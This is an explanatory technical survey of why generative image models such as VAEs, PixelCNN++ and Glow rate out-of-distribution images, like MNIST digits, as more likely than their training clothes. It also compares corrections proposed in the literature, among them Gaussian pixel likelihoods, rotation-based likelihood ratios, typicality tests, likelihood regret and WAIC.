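A VAE needs a formula, called the pixel distribution, to turn its prediction for each pixel into a log-likelihood for the pixel's actual value. *Bayesian Autoencoders*, by Yong, Pearce and Brintrup, attributes the high scores of digits to this formula. With the most common formula, a black pixel scores higher than a gray one even when the VAE predicts both exactly.

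### The best score a pixel can get

Put the pixel values on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white), and let $\hat{x}_i$ be the predicted value of pixel $i$. The Bernoulli log-likelihood of an image is

$$\sum_{i=1}^{D} \big[\,x_i \log \hat{x}_i + (1 - x_i)\log(1 - \hat{x}_i)\,\big].$$

The Bernoulli distribution describes outcomes that are either 0 or 1, so it suits images with only black and white pixels. Loaiza-Ganem and Cunningham (2019) point out in *The continuous Bernoulli* that researchers also routinely apply it to grayscale images. The practice goes back to the paper that introduced VAEs, and tutorials for popular software libraries repeat it.

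For any actual pixel value $x$, the formula gives its highest score when the prediction equals $x$. That maximum is $\log 1 = 0$ for a black pixel and $\log 0.5 = -0.69$ nats for a mid-gray pixel of value 0.5. (A nat is the unit of the natural logarithm, about 1.44 bits.) With perfect reconstruction, a black image of 784 pixels therefore scores 0, and a mid-gray one scores −543 nats.

Splitting a pixel's score into two parts shows where the preference comes from:

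$$x \log \hat{x} + (1-x)\log(1-\hat{x}) = -h(x) - d(x, \hat{x}).$$

The term $d(x,\hat{x})$ is a Kullback–Leibler divergence that measures the error in the prediction and is zero when the prediction is exact. The other term, $h(x) = -x\log x - (1-x)\log(1-x)$, depends only on the image, so training cannot change it. It is zero for black and white pixels and largest for mid-gray ones.

In a hypothetical example, a VAE trained on clothing reconstructs a garment perfectly. Half of the garment's 784 pixels are black and half are mid-gray, so it scores −272 nats. The VAE also reconstructs the background of a digit perfectly, but it predicts mid-gray for all 149 of the digit's white stroke pixels. Each of those pixels scores $\log 0.5$, the same as a perfectly reconstructed mid-gray pixel. The digit's total is therefore −103 nats, which is higher than the garment's even though the VAE got every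 stroke pixel wrong.

The Bernoulli formula also has a technical fault when applied to gray values. A probability density must integrate to one over all possible values, and this formula doesn't. Loaiza-Ganem and Cunningham fixed that with the continuous Bernoulli distribution, which multiplies the formula by the missing constant:

$$p(x \mid \lambda) = C(\lambda)\,\lambda^x(1-\lambda)^{1-x}, \qquad C(\lambda) = \frac{2\tanh^{-1}(1-2\lambda)}{1-2\lambda},$$

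with $C(0.5) = 2$. The decoder now outputs $\lambda$, and the predicted pixel value is the mean of the distribution, which generally differs from $\lambda$. The constant is smallest at $\lambda = 0.5$ and grows without limit as $\lambda$ approaches 0 or 1. The repair therefore makes the preference for black and white stronger.

The table gives the score of a perfectly predicted pixel under both formulas and under a Gaussian with its variance fixed at 1.

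| Pixel value | Bernoulli (nats) | Continuous Bernoulli (nats) | Gaussian, fixed variance (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (black) | 0 | no upper limit | 0 |
| 0.01 | −0.06 | 3.61 | 0 |
| 0.1 | −0.33 | 1.30 | 0 |
| 0.25 | −0.56 | 0.41 | 0 |
| 0.5 | −0.69 | 0 | 0 |

Values above 0.5 mirror those below, so 0.9 scores the same as 0.1. Positive scores are possible because a density can exceed one.

Apart from a constant, the Gaussian score is $-\tfrac{1}{2}(x-\hat{x})^2$. It depends only on the size of the error, so a perfect prediction scores the same at every gray level. In the example above, the garment would score 0 and the digit about −19 nats, which correctly ranks the garment above the digit.

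This holds only if the variance is fixed. Many decoders predict a variance for each pixel along with the mean. *Optimizing Latent Dimension Allocation in Hierarchical VAEs* (2025) describes this version alongside the Bernoulli one. If such a decoder learned a standard deviation of 0.01 for black background and 0.1 for fabric, each well-predicted black pixel would score 2.3 nats more than a well-predicted fabric pixel, so the formula would again favor black background.

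### Switching to a Gaussian

Yong and colleagues tested the three formulas on Fashion-MNIST and MNIST. They trained VAEs, ordinary autoencoders (which have no random element in their latent code) and several Bayesian autoencoders, which use many plausible settings of the network's weights instead of one. One of the Bayesian versions was an ensemble of five separately trained networks. They used the average reconstruction log-likelihood as the score for every model.

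With the ensemble, the share of black pixels in an image correlated at 0.81 with the Bernoulli score and 0.87 with the continuous Bernoulli score. These correlations are close to the 0.85 that Ren and colleagues reported for PixelCNN++, and they have the same weakness if they were calculated on both datasets pooled together. However, the Gaussian score showed no such dependence on the same two datasets.

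The table gives the AUROC for digits when the models had trained on clothes.

| Model and score | Bernoulli | Continuous Bernoulli | Gaussian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder, log-likelihood | 0.230 | 0.203 | 0.978 |
| VAE, average log-likelihood | 0.393 | 0.301 | 0.987 |
| Ensemble, average log-likelihood | 0.230 | 0.191 | 0.976 |
| VAE, variance of log-likelihood | 0.982 | 0.995 | 0.948 |
| Ensemble, variance of log-likelihood | 0.999 | 0.999 | 0.998 |

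Changing the formula turned an inverted ranking into a nearly perfect one in all three kinds of model. The continuous Bernoulli did slightly worse than the ordinary one, as its stronger bias toward black would suggest. It's a better model in other respects, and Loaiza-Ganem and Cunningham found that it improved the bound on the log-likelihood of MNIST digits by about 300 nats.

These comparisons change two things at once, because a network trained with a different formula also learns different weights. Another result from Yong and colleagues avoids this problem. They compared the reconstructions from a single VAE, trained with the Bernoulli formula, with the original images using several measures of similarity. To a human eye, the VAE had turned the digits into something like clothes. By mean squared error, structural similarity and normalized mutual information, the digits were reconstructed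 less well than the clothes. Only the Bernoulli formula failed to separate them, even though the reconstructions contained evidence that the digits were outliers.

### Using the variance of the score

Yong and colleagues' second fix keeps the Bernoulli formula. For each image, they drew 100 codes from the VAE's encoder, computed a log-likelihood for each, and used the variance of those log-likelihoods as the outlier score. For the ensemble, they used the variance across its five networks. The results, in the last two rows of the table, are good under every formula.

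Splitting the Bernoulli score into $h$ and $d$ shows why the black pixels stop mattering. The image is the same in all 100 computations, so $h(x)$ is constant and the variance comes only from the prediction error. That error presumably varies more for digits because the VAE doesn't reconstruct them consistently.

The variance is less dependable than it appears from these rows. With digits as the training data and clothes as the outliers, the average log-likelihood had an AUROC of at least 0.99 in every model, but the AUROC of the variance was as low as 0.636 in one Bayesian autoencoder.

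### Problems with the Gaussian

Chauhan and colleagues object that a Gaussian is theoretically wrong for pixels because they have a limited range. With a variance of 1 and a predicted value of 0.5, only 38% of the Gaussian's probability lies between black and white, and the rest falls on values that no pixel can have. Yong and colleagues acknowledge the mismatch but call the Gaussian surprisingly effective.

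Cutting the Gaussian off at 0 and 1 and rescaling the rest would make it a proper distribution but would also bring back some of the bias. A narrow curve centered on 0 loses half its area to the cut, so rescaling doubles its height and adds 0.69 nats to the score of a black pixel, while a narrow curve centered on 0.5 barely changes. Chauhan and colleagues found that VAEs with this truncated Gaussian also need a correction.

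The objection seems minor for outlier detection, because ranking images by squared error is reasonable whether or not the error corresponds to a valid probability. But the objection does make the Gaussian result better evidence about reconstruction error than about likelihood.

More seriously, the fix failed on color images. The next table gives Yong and colleagues' AUROCs for VAEs on CIFAR-10 photographs and SVHN house numbers, with the clothes and digits for comparison.

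| Training data | Outliers | Bernoulli | Gaussian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | MNIST | 0.393 | 0.987 |
| MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | 1.00 | 0.999 |
| SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 0.455 | 0.973 |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 0.604 | 0.045 |

On the color pair, the Gaussian score rates photographs as more outlying than house numbers, whether the VAE trained on photographs or on house numbers. The 0.973 is therefore weak evidence of what the VAE learned from house numbers. The score mostly tracks how hard an image is to reconstruct, and blurry house numbers are easy to reconstruct. With clothes and digits, the Gaussian score detects the outliers whichever dataset the VAE trained on, so there it must reflect the training data.

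Yong and colleagues suggest that their CIFAR-10 models had learned to copy their inputs. The reconstructions closely resembled the inputs even for images of house numbers, so the reconstruction error is of little use for telling where an image came from. The variance also failed, with an AUROC of 0.051 for the Bernoulli VAE.

The Gaussian fix might also work less well on clothes and digits if the VAE can copy digits it wasn't trained on. Yong and colleagues' clothing VAE had a code of only 20 numbers and redrew digits as garments. Xiao and colleagues trained a clothing VAE with a code of 100 numbers, and it reconstructed digits surprisingly well. They didn't test a Gaussian on it, so we don't know how well squared error would have worked.

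An autoencoder can miss outliers even when its code is very short. *Autoencoders for Anomaly Detection are Unreliable* (2025) trained autoencoders with two-number codes on a few classes of MNIST digits. Some regions of the code space contained hardly any training digits but still had low reconstruction error, including one at the edge of the region for 1s. An outlier whose code falls in such a region can pass as normal under any formula based on reconstruction.

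### Subtracting the best possible score

Chauhan and colleagues keep a pixel distribution with a limited range and remove its preference afterwards. They compute the score the image would get if the VAE had reconstructed it perfectly, and subtract that from the actual log-likelihood (which is the same as dividing the likelihoods):

$$\log p^{c}(x) = \log p_\theta(x) - \log p(x; \lambda^*).$$

Here $\lambda^*$ holds the decoder outputs that would give each pixel its best possible score. For the ordinary Bernoulli formula, the second term is $-\sum_i h(x_i)$, so the subtraction removes exactly the part that doesn't depend on the prediction. In the earlier example, the garment goes from −272 nats to 0, and the digit stays at −103. For the continuous Bernoulli, Chauhan and colleagues find $\lambda^*$ with a numerical search. The score of an exactly black pixel has no upper limit, so the search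 must stop at some point, and that point determines how much the correction subtracts for each black pixel.

The method needs no second network or retraining. It resembles Serrà and colleagues' subtraction of an image's compressed length, but the best possible score depends only on how many pixels have each value. Shuffling an image's pixels therefore leaves that score unchanged, but would make the compressed file much longer. When this correction works, it does so without any information about texture or shape.

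Brightness isn't the only property that shifts the scores. Under the continuous Bernoulli, a VAE trained on celebrity faces gave its highest likelihoods to faces that contrasted strongly with a dark background. Chauhan and colleagues therefore also standardize the contrast of every image, in training and in testing:

$$x_i \leftarrow \min\!\left(\max\!\left(0, \frac{x_i - P_5}{P_{95} - P_5}\right), 1\right),$$

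where $P_5$ and $P_{95}$ are the 5th and 95th percentiles of the image's pixel values. If these are 0.2 and 0.6, a pixel of 0.4 becomes 0.5, and everything above 0.6 becomes white. This step, called contrast stretching, changes a typical digit very little, because its 5th percentile is already black and its 95th falls inside a bright stroke. A dark, low-contrast garment changes much more. The formula is undefined for an image of a single color, where the two percentiles are equal.

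### Results on grayscale images

Chauhan and colleagues trained VAEs on four grayscale datasets: MNIST, Fashion-MNIST, handwritten letters from EMNIST, and photographs of hands making sign-language letters. They tested each VAE on the other three datasets and on random noise, and averaged the results over six training runs.

With both steps in place, the clothing VAE separated digits from clothes with an AUROC of 1.00, and it scored at or near that level on most of the other outliers. The garments with the highest corrected scores also looked more typical than those with the highest plain likelihood. Averaged over all the grayscale tests, the correction did about as well as the likelihood ratio, likelihood regret and WAIC. It took far less computation than likelihood regret, which re-optimizes the encoder for every image. Subtracting the length of a PNG file did relatively poorly on the clothing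 VAE.

The perfect score comes from the subtraction and the contrast stretching together, so we can't credit it to the subtraction alone. Chauhan and colleagues report that the stretching mattered most for color images and helped even when applied only at test time. Training on images with randomly varied brightness and contrast made little difference or slightly worsened the results.

The choice of preprocessing can matter for grayscale images too. Chauhan and colleagues replaced contrast stretching with ZCA whitening, which evens out the variance within each image. The VAE trained on clothing images still detected every digit, but its AUROC on the sign-language photographs was 0.42, worse than guessing. Ren and colleagues' background model also performed unevenly across datasets.

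The correction also did badly for VAEs trained on CIFAR-10. The AUROC was between 0.37 and 0.66 for every kind of outlier except noise. Chauhan and colleagues suspected that the ten categories of photographs were too varied for a VAE. Training on a single category, such as ships or frogs, raised the average AUROC by 6 to 20 percentage points, which supports their explanation but leaves much of the problem unsolved.

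### Models that give every gray level its own probability

Some VAEs use a categorical pixel distribution, like the original PixelCNN's. In theory, this distribution doesn't favor any of the 256 gray levels, because the decoder can give any of them a probability of up to 1. Yet Chauhan and colleagues' categorical VAE, trained on celebrity faces, gave higher likelihoods to black and white than to gray.

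The proposed explanation is that the decoder is never certain. If it can narrow a pixel down only to within 5 gray levels in either direction, and treats those values as equally likely, a mid-gray pixel has 11 possible values. The actual value then gets a probability of 1/11, which is a negative log-likelihood of 3.46 bits. No values lie below black, so a black pixel has only 6 possible values and a negative log-likelihood of 2.58 bits. The decoder's average outputs fit this explanation, with narrower peaks for dark and bright pixels than for middle grays. PixelCNN++'s rule for the lowest and highest gray levels gives black a similar advantage.

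No equation gives the size of this effect, so Chauhan and colleagues measure it on the training images:

1. Run each training image through the VAE, and record the probability that the decoder gave to the actual value of each pixel.
2. For each gray level, average these probabilities over the pixels with that value in an image, and then over all the images.
3. Store the logarithms of the 256 averages in a table.
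4. For a new image, look up the entry for each pixel, and subtract these entries from the image's log-likelihood.

Suppose the average probability in the table is 0.9 for black pixels in clothing images and 0.02 for all other pixels. A garment with 392 black pixels should then take about 2,272 bits, and a digit with 635 should take about 938. If the garment actually takes 2,300 bits and the digit 1,300, the garment takes 28 bits more than expected and the digit 362 more, so the corrected score flags the digit.

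This table reflects more than the effect of the ends of the range. If black pixels in clothing images are easy to predict because they lie in empty areas, that also raises the average for black, and the correction removes that effect too. We therefore can't tell from the correction's success how much of the bias comes from the pixel distribution and how much from the predictable background.

Xiao and colleagues' figures help answer that question because their VAE had categorical outputs. The table gives average bits per dimension for three models trained on Fashion-MNIST.

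| Images | VAE | Glow | PixelCNN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | 3.20 | 3.25 | 2.68 |
| MNIST | 2.18 | 2.10 | 1.51 |
| One random gray level per image | 4.21 | 1.35 | 4.01 |

The VAE assigns digits a higher likelihood than clothes by 1.02 bits per dimension, and the other two models do so by 1.15 and 1.17. The Bernoulli formula doesn't contribute to any of these gaps. Glow has no pixel distribution, because a flow computes one density for the whole image.

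The effect at the ends of the range could explain part of the VAE's gap. In the example with a spread of 5 gray levels, a black pixel takes 0.87 fewer bits to encode than a mid-gray one. Black pixels make up about 81% of a digit image and 50% of a clothing image, which would give digits an advantage of about 0.27 bits per dimension, roughly a quarter of the gap. The advantage would be larger if the decoder assigned black all the probability that would otherwise fall below 0. But such a decoder is predicting black well, which makes this explanation hard to distinguish from the one based on the background.

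The plain gray images in the last row of the table are as simple as images can be, but the VAE and PixelCNN both scored them as less likely than clothes. These two models don't give an area a high likelihood merely for being uniform, so the black color of a digit's background seems to matter, not just its simplicity. Glow scored the gray images as more likely than clothes, so this doesn't apply to every model trained on clothes.

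Yong and colleagues attribute the failures in several earlier papers to the Bernoulli formula. That explanation fits Choi and colleagues' VAE, which used the formula and did about as badly on digits as Yong and colleagues' own. It can't explain the reversals found by Nalisnick and colleagues and by Ren and colleagues, because none of their models used the formula.

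## Can a single trained model be corrected on its own?

The likelihood ratio needs a second density model, and the score $S$ needs a file compressor. Chauhan and colleagues' correction needs neither, but it removes only the bias of a VAE's pixel distribution. Several other methods that start from a single trained model compare an image with rearranged copies of itself, treat a very high likelihood as a possible sign of an outlier, or refit part of the model to each new image.

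### Removing layers from PixelCNN++

In *Shaken, and Stirred*, Umapathi and colleagues looked for a difference in how PixelCNN++ predicts familiar images and outliers. Their network has layers at four resolutions, halving at each step from the full 32-by-32 image in the outermost layers to 4 by 4 in the innermost. Each position in the innermost layers corresponds to an 8-by-8 block of pixels, so these layers connect distant parts of the image, while the outer layers connect neighboring pixels.

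A network was trained on CIFAR-10 photographs, and its inner layers were then removed one resolution after another. Without the 4-by-4 layers, the log-likelihood of SVHN house numbers hardly changed, but that of photographs fell noticeably. Removing the 8-by-8 and 16-by-16 layers had a much larger effect on the house numbers. In a separate test of the direct connections between layers of the same resolution, cutting the outermost connections lowered the likelihood most.

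PixelCNN++ therefore seems to predict outliers almost entirely from nearby pixels, and to use an image's overall layout only when the image is of a familiar kind. The evidence shows only relative importance, because Umapathi and colleagues expressed each drop as a share of the total drop for that dataset. They ran this experiment only on color images.

The researchers measured how PixelCNN++ computes its likelihoods for clothes and digits. It predicted digits slightly less accurately than clothes, but its predicted distributions were much narrower for digits, which raised their likelihood more than the larger errors lowered it. The researchers attribute the narrower distributions to the black background. The larger errors are consistent with the earlier estimate that pen strokes take more bits per pixel than fabric.

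### Subtracting the likelihood of a rotated copy

If an outlier's high likelihood comes from local prediction, it should barely change under a large-scale rearrangement that keeps most neighboring pixels together, such as turning the image upside down. Umapathi and colleagues trained a PixelCNN++ on celebrity faces and found that it gave upside-down faces consistently lower likelihoods than upright ones. Traffic signs, which were not in the training data, got practically the same likelihood either way up.

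Their score is the difference between the two log-likelihoods:

$$\log p_{\mathrm{LR}}(x) = \log p_\theta(x) - \log p_\theta(x'),$$

where $x'$ is the rearranged copy. A low score marks an outlier.

The rotated copy has the same pixel values as the original, so it has the same number of black pixels. If the model predicts black equally well in both, the background cancels, whereas a background model trained on noisy images leaves half a bit per black pixel. The cancellation is still approximate because a black pixel that follows a stroke takes more bits than one in an empty area, and rotating the image changes which pixels follow strokes.

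In an invented example, a model needs 2,300 bits to encode a garment upright and 2,700 bits to encode it sideways, while a digit needs 1,300 and 1,310. Plain likelihood favors the digit by 1,000 bits. Subtracting the upright count from the sideways count gives a score of 400 for the garment and 10 for the digit, which favors the garment by 390 bits.

This is a likelihood ratio whose background model needs no training. Rotating an image only rearranges its pixels, so if every image gets the likelihood of its rotated copy, the probabilities of all images still add up to one. The second term is therefore also a density model, but of rotated clothes. It has the right background statistics because its "training data" are the original garments in another orientation.

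A single rotation isn't always enough. A model trained on house numbers gave upright and upside-down images about the same likelihood, because 0, 1 and 8 look much the same upside down and a 6 becomes a 9. A quarter turn lowered the likelihood. Umapathi and colleagues therefore use a procedure they call "stirring", which adds up the score over seven copies of the image: three rotated by 90, 180 and 270 degrees, one mirrored, and three mirrored and then rotated by the same angles.

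### Shuffling patches

Stirring has less effect on models trained on MNIST digits or EMNIST letters. Strokes and edges are simple enough for PixelCNN++ to predict in any orientation, so the likelihoods of the stirred characters largely overlap with those of the originals.

The alternative, "shaking", cuts the image into quarters and rearranges them so that none stays in place. There are nine ways to do this, including swapping the top and bottom halves and swapping the left and right halves. Each gives a different copy of the image, and the score is again the sum of the nine differences.

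Cutting the image into smaller pieces generally made detection worse. One likely reason is that smaller pieces create more seams, which separate pixels that used to be neighbors, so the local part of the likelihood no longer cancels. Combining rotation with shuffling did not clearly improve detection.

Both procedures have trouble with random noise. A rotated noise image is still noise, so its score should be near zero. But its log-likelihood is so large and negative that small relative differences between the copies amount to many bits, so the scores scatter widely. On grayscale noise, the AUROC of stirring fell as low as 0.55.

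Umapathi and colleagues deal with this by checking the plain likelihood first. They compute the median log-likelihood of the training images and the median absolute deviation from it, then flag any new image whose log-likelihood is more than three deviations below the median. Only the remaining images go through stirring or shaking. This works because plain likelihood detects noise easily and fails mainly on images whose likelihood is too high.

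### Results on grayscale images

Umapathi and colleagues trained a PixelCNN++ on each of five grayscale datasets: MNIST, Fashion-MNIST, EMNIST letters, photographs of sign-language letters, and CLEVR, a set of computer-drawn scenes with simple solid shapes. They tested each model on the other four datasets, on noise and on single-color images, for a total of 30 pairs. Stirring gave a near-perfect AUROC on most pairs. On average, stirring and shaking each improved on plain likelihood by about 14% and on the score $S$, computed with the best of three compressors, by about 2%.

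With clothes as the training data and digits as the outliers, stirring had an AUROC of 0.98, close to what Ren and colleagues reported for the likelihood ratio. On average, stirring beat Umapathi and colleagues' replication of the ratio by about 48% on the grayscale pairs. That margin probably exaggerates the advantage, since the replication reached an AUROC of only 0.75 on digits.

Stirring did clearly worse on one pair than on the others, with an AUROC of about 0.82 when the model was trained on EMNIST letters and tested on MNIST digits. A handwritten 0 can be identical to an O, a 1 to an I, and a 5 can be very close to an S. The letter model also reconstructed digits much better than clothes. Many of these digits are hardly outliers, so a background correction should not be expected to separate them from letters.

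Stirring and shaking require more likelihood calculations, eight per image for stirring and ten for shaking. In tests on color images, stirring took 14 milliseconds per image and shaking took 18, compared with 5 for $S$. The replicated likelihood ratio took 8 milliseconds, plus the time to train the background model.

The method helps other models less. On grayscale images, the average improvement over plain likelihood was about 6% for stirring and 11% for shaking with Glow, and 8% and 10% with VAEs. On color images, the gain averaged over the two procedures was largest for PixelCNN++, smaller for Glow and smallest for VAEs, the same order as the models' dependence on neighboring pixels. The grayscale gains for Glow and VAEs are too close to show that order. For the VAEs, Umapathi and colleagues also added Chauhan and colleagues' contrast stretching and correction for the pixel distribution.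 That correction is the same for an image and its rearranged copy, so it cancels out of the difference and can affect only the initial check for low likelihoods.

### Likelihoods that are too high

A model trained on clothes gives a black image a much higher likelihood than any typical garment, yet nobody would expect it to generate one. A biased coin shows how both can be true. If a coin lands heads 90% of the time, the most likely sequence of 100 flips is 100 heads, with a probability of about 1 in 38,000. Any particular sequence with 90 heads and 10 tails is about 3.5 billion times less likely, but there are 17 trillion such sequences, and together they have a probability of 13%.

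A sequence of 100 heads takes 15.2 bits to encode, and one with 10 tails takes 46.9, which is also the entropy of 100 flips. Nearly all sequences the coin produces take close to 47 bits. In information theory, these sequences are the typical set. Someone who saw 100 heads in a row would have good reason to doubt that they came from this coin, even though that is the single most likely sequence.

High-dimensional Gaussians behave the same way. Choi and colleagues give the example of a standard Gaussian with 784 dimensions, the number of pixels in an MNIST image. The density is highest at the center, but almost all samples lie about $\sqrt{784} = 28$ units away from it. At that distance, the log-density is 392 nats (about 566 bits) lower than at the center.

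Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, conjecture that the high likelihoods of outliers are a case of this phenomenon. They propose to flag a batch of $M$ images if its average negative log-likelihood is too far from the model's entropy $\hat{H}$ in either direction:

$$\left|\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} -\log p_\theta(x_m) - \hat{H}\right| > \epsilon.$$

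They set up the test as follows:

1. Estimate $\hat{H}$ by the average negative log-likelihood of the training images.
2. Draw 50 random batches of $M$ images from held-out data of the same kind, and calculate how far each batch's average lies from $\hat{H}$.
3. Set $\epsilon$ at the 99th percentile of these distances, which should give about 1% false alarms.

Estimating the entropy from images the model generates is closer to the theory, but it worked worse. With Glow, this version flagged no batches of printed letters, even with 25 images per batch.

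The test doesn't remove the background's contribution. Blank pixels still raise a digit's likelihood, and the test treats the excess as evidence that the digit is an outlier. The test adds almost no computation, because it requires computing only one likelihood per new image.

### Why the typicality test needs batches

Garments vary so much in likelihood that a typical digit can fall within their range. Suppose garments average 2,300 bits with a standard deviation of 600, digits average 1,400 with a standard deviation of 300, and both follow bell curves. The standard deviation of a batch's average is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of images, so larger batches allow a tighter threshold. The table shows the results for a 1% false alarm rate.

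| Images per batch | Spread of garment averages (bits) | Threshold $\epsilon$ (bits) | Digit batches flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 600 | 1,546 | 2% |
| 2 | 424 | 1,093 | 18% |
| 10 | 190 | 489 | nearly 100% |

These numbers are invented, but Nalisnick and colleagues found a similar pattern. The next table gives the share of batches that their test flagged when the model was trained on Fashion-MNIST. An ideal test would score 0 on Fashion-MNIST and 1 on the other two datasets.

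| Model | Images per batch | Fashion-MNIST | MNIST | notMNIST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glow | 2 | 0.02 | 0.14 | 0.08 |
| Glow | 10 | 0.02 | 1.00 | 0.69 |
| Glow | 25 | 0.01 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| PixelCNN | 2 | 0.03 | 0.56 | 0.01 |
| PixelCNN | 10 | 0.04 | 1.00 | 0.01 |
| PixelCNN | 25 | 0.05 | 1.00 | 0.01 |
| VAE | 2 | 0.03 | 0.37 | 0.99 |
| VAE | 10 | 0.04 | 0.94 | 1.00 |
| VAE | 25 | 0.04 | 0.96 | 1.00 |

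With batches of 10 images, all of them outliers, the test caught digits almost every time under all three models. In the invented example, one digit among nine garments would shift the average by only 90 bits, far less than the threshold of 489. Xiao and colleagues object that needing batches greatly limits such tests, because detectors usually have to test one image at a time.

Larger batches can't help the typicality test detect the printed letters of notMNIST. PixelCNN gave letters almost exactly the same distribution of likelihoods as clothes, so the average likelihood of a batch doesn't distinguish them. Nalisnick and colleagues also tried a test that compares batches using the gradient of the log-likelihood with respect to the pixels. With the same PixelCNN, this test flagged every batch of 10 letters, so the model does contain information that separates letters from clothes. But it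 flagged only 27% of the batches of 10 digits, so it can't simply replace the typicality test.

For Glow, Nalisnick and colleagues also measured how far an image's position $z$ lies from the sphere on which most samples of the Gaussian fall. This test detected 96% of two-image letter batches but no digit batches of any size. The digits are apparently about as far from the center as the garments. The researchers suggest that the full likelihood may detect the digits because it also includes the stretching term.

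One can apply the test to a single image, but it may flag ordinary images that are simple. *The Signal in the Noise* did this with a flow trained on CIFAR-10. The AUROC on house numbers rose from 0.105 with likelihood alone to 0.790 with the test, but the images it ranked as most outlying were mostly CIFAR-10 photographs with plain backgrounds. For clothes, the false alarms would probably be sandals and other items surrounded by a lot of black.

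### Refitting the encoder to each image

Xiao and colleagues developed a correction for VAEs called likelihood regret. A VAE's encoder turns an image into the mean and variance of a distribution over codes. Training adjusts the encoder to work well on average for clothes, so it should already find a nearly ideal code for a new garment. For a digit, there is likely to be a much better code than the one the encoder gives. Likelihood regret measures how much the score improves when that better code replaces the encoder's own:

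$$\mathrm{LR}(x) = \mathcal{L}(x; \theta^*, \hat{\tau}(x)) - \mathcal{L}(x; \theta^*, \phi^*).$$

Here $\mathcal{L}$ is the VAE's lower bound on the log-likelihood, $\theta^*$ is the trained decoder, and $\phi^*$ is the trained encoder. The term $\hat{\tau}(x)$ is the mean and variance that give the image $x$ the highest bound. To find them, Xiao and colleagues keep the decoder fixed and improve either the encoder's weights or the mean and variance directly, in small steps. They discard the changes before scoring the next image. They treat an image with high regret as an outlier.

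The decoder should predict a blank border well both before and after the refitting, so the border contributes little to the regret. Suppose a garment takes 2,500 bits with the original encoder and 2,480 after refitting, while a digit takes 1,700 and 1,500. The digit has the higher likelihood both times, but its regret is 200 bits and the garment's is only 20. With a Bernoulli pixel distribution, subtracting one score from the other would also remove the part that depends only on the image's gray levels.

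The table gives AUROCs for a VAE trained on Fashion-MNIST. KMNIST contains handwritten Japanese characters, and each single-gray image has one random gray level.

| Outliers | Likelihood | Regret, refitting the encoder | Regret, refitting only the mean and variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.201 | 0.988 | 0.967 |
| KMNIST | 0.731 | 0.994 | 0.983 |
| notMNIST | 0.943 | 0.999 | 1.00 |
| Single gray | 0.928 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
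| Noise | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.963 |

The same paper also shows a curve for digits with an AUROC of 0.999 for regret and 0.165 for likelihood. Regret corrects the reversal almost completely by either pair of numbers. On the same VAE, $S$ reached 0.946 on digits with PNG and 0.553 with JPEG2000.

Likelihood regret depends on the model's narrow latent code. When Xiao and colleagues refitted the decoder along with the encoder, the AUROC on digits fell to 0.124, and refitting the decoder alone gave 0.189. They explain that a decoder can quickly overfit to any single image, outlier or not. That would explain scores near 0.5, but not scores this far below it. The reason may be that garment images take more bits to encode at first, so refitting the decoder can save more bits on them than on digits.

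This makes regret hard to apply to PixelCNN++ or Glow, which have no short code between image and prediction. Xiao and colleagues think it could be extended if someone can define a suitable part of the model to refit. Refitting is also slow compared with the other methods. It took up to 0.3 seconds per image on average, about as long as estimating the VAE's likelihood, whereas stirring a color image under PixelCNN++ took 14 milliseconds.

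### Disagreement between several models

Choi and colleagues use several trained models instead of one. They train five with different random starting points and combine their log-likelihoods in a score called WAIC, after the Watanabe–Akaike information criterion from statistics:

$$\mathrm{WAIC}(x) = \mathbb{E}_\theta[\log p_\theta(x)] - \mathrm{Var}_\theta[\log p_\theta(x)].$$

The score uses the mean and variance across the five models, and a low score marks an outlier. The method assumes that models trained on the same clothing images should assign similar likelihoods to new clothing images and more varied likelihoods to any other images.

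All five models probably predict blank areas well, so the background should add little to the variance. But it still adds its full amount to the mean, which the variance has to outweigh. Ren and colleagues' PixelCNN++ averages of 2,289 bits for garments and 1,286 for digits differ by about 695 nats. If all five models gave each garment the same log-likelihood, their log-likelihoods for a digit would need a standard deviation of more than 26 nats, about 3% of the digit's total, to reverse the order. The result also depends on the unit, because switching from nats to bits multiplies the mean by 1.44 but the variance by 2.08, giving the variance more weight.

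The published WAIC results for clothes and digits conflict, but they may be reconcilable, because WAIC improved on plain likelihood in both cases. Choi and colleagues got an AUROC of 0.766 on digits using WAIC with five VAEs, compared with 0.423 for the likelihood of a single one. Ren and colleagues used PixelCNN++, which had a much worse reversal to begin with. WAIC raised its AUROC from 0.089 to 0.221, which is still below chance.

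Later tests on color images were also disappointing. With CIFAR-10 as the training data and house numbers as the outliers, Choi and colleagues had reported a perfect AUROC using five Glow models, but Nalisnick and colleagues could not reproduce this with five of their own. *The Signal in the Noise* reports an AUROC of 0.332 for an ensemble of newer flows, whose log-likelihoods varied about as much for photographs as for house numbers. The paper suggests that these flows' likelihoods vary less between training runs, which would leave WAIC with little disagreement to measure.

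Choi and colleagues were puzzled by WAIC's success. When they fitted an ensemble to samples from a Gaussian, WAIC was highest at the center, as the likelihood is, so it can't be used to test whether a point is typical.

The paper also reports that a single VAE beat the ensemble when scored using only the rate, the part of the VAE's training objective that measures how far an image's code distribution is from the distribution of codes in general. The rate leaves out the pixel predictions, so blank pixels can't raise it directly, and its AUROC on digits was 0.871. However, for all eight kinds of outlier tested on clothing models, the paper lists exactly the same figures for a different method based on an ensemble of another type of image generator. One set is probably a copy of the other, so 0.871 may not be the rate's result.

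### Testing whether an image maps to noise

Two methods from 2026 use more of a model's computation than its final likelihood. *The Signal in the Noise* uses a continuous normalizing flow, which turns an image into noise gradually instead of through a fixed series of layers. If the flow fits its training data well, an image similar to that data should become numbers that look like independent draws from a standard Gaussian. A 28-by-28 image would give 784 of these numbers, enough to run a statistical test on a single image.

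The method first uses the Anderson–Darling statistic to check whether the numbers have the right bell-shaped distribution. It then checks for repeating patterns by splitting the numbers into frequencies and dividing the standard deviation of the frequencies' strengths by their mean. This ratio should be close to 1 for pure noise and higher when there are patterns. The method ranks each result against those from held-out images of the familiar kind and uses the more extreme rank as the outlier score.

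Neither check uses the likelihood, so a blank background can't hide an outlier by raising its likelihood. The method needs no outliers for tuning, and the checks take much less time than running the flow. On CIFAR-10 and house numbers, the method had an AUROC of 0.946, compared with 0.790 for the single-image typicality test.

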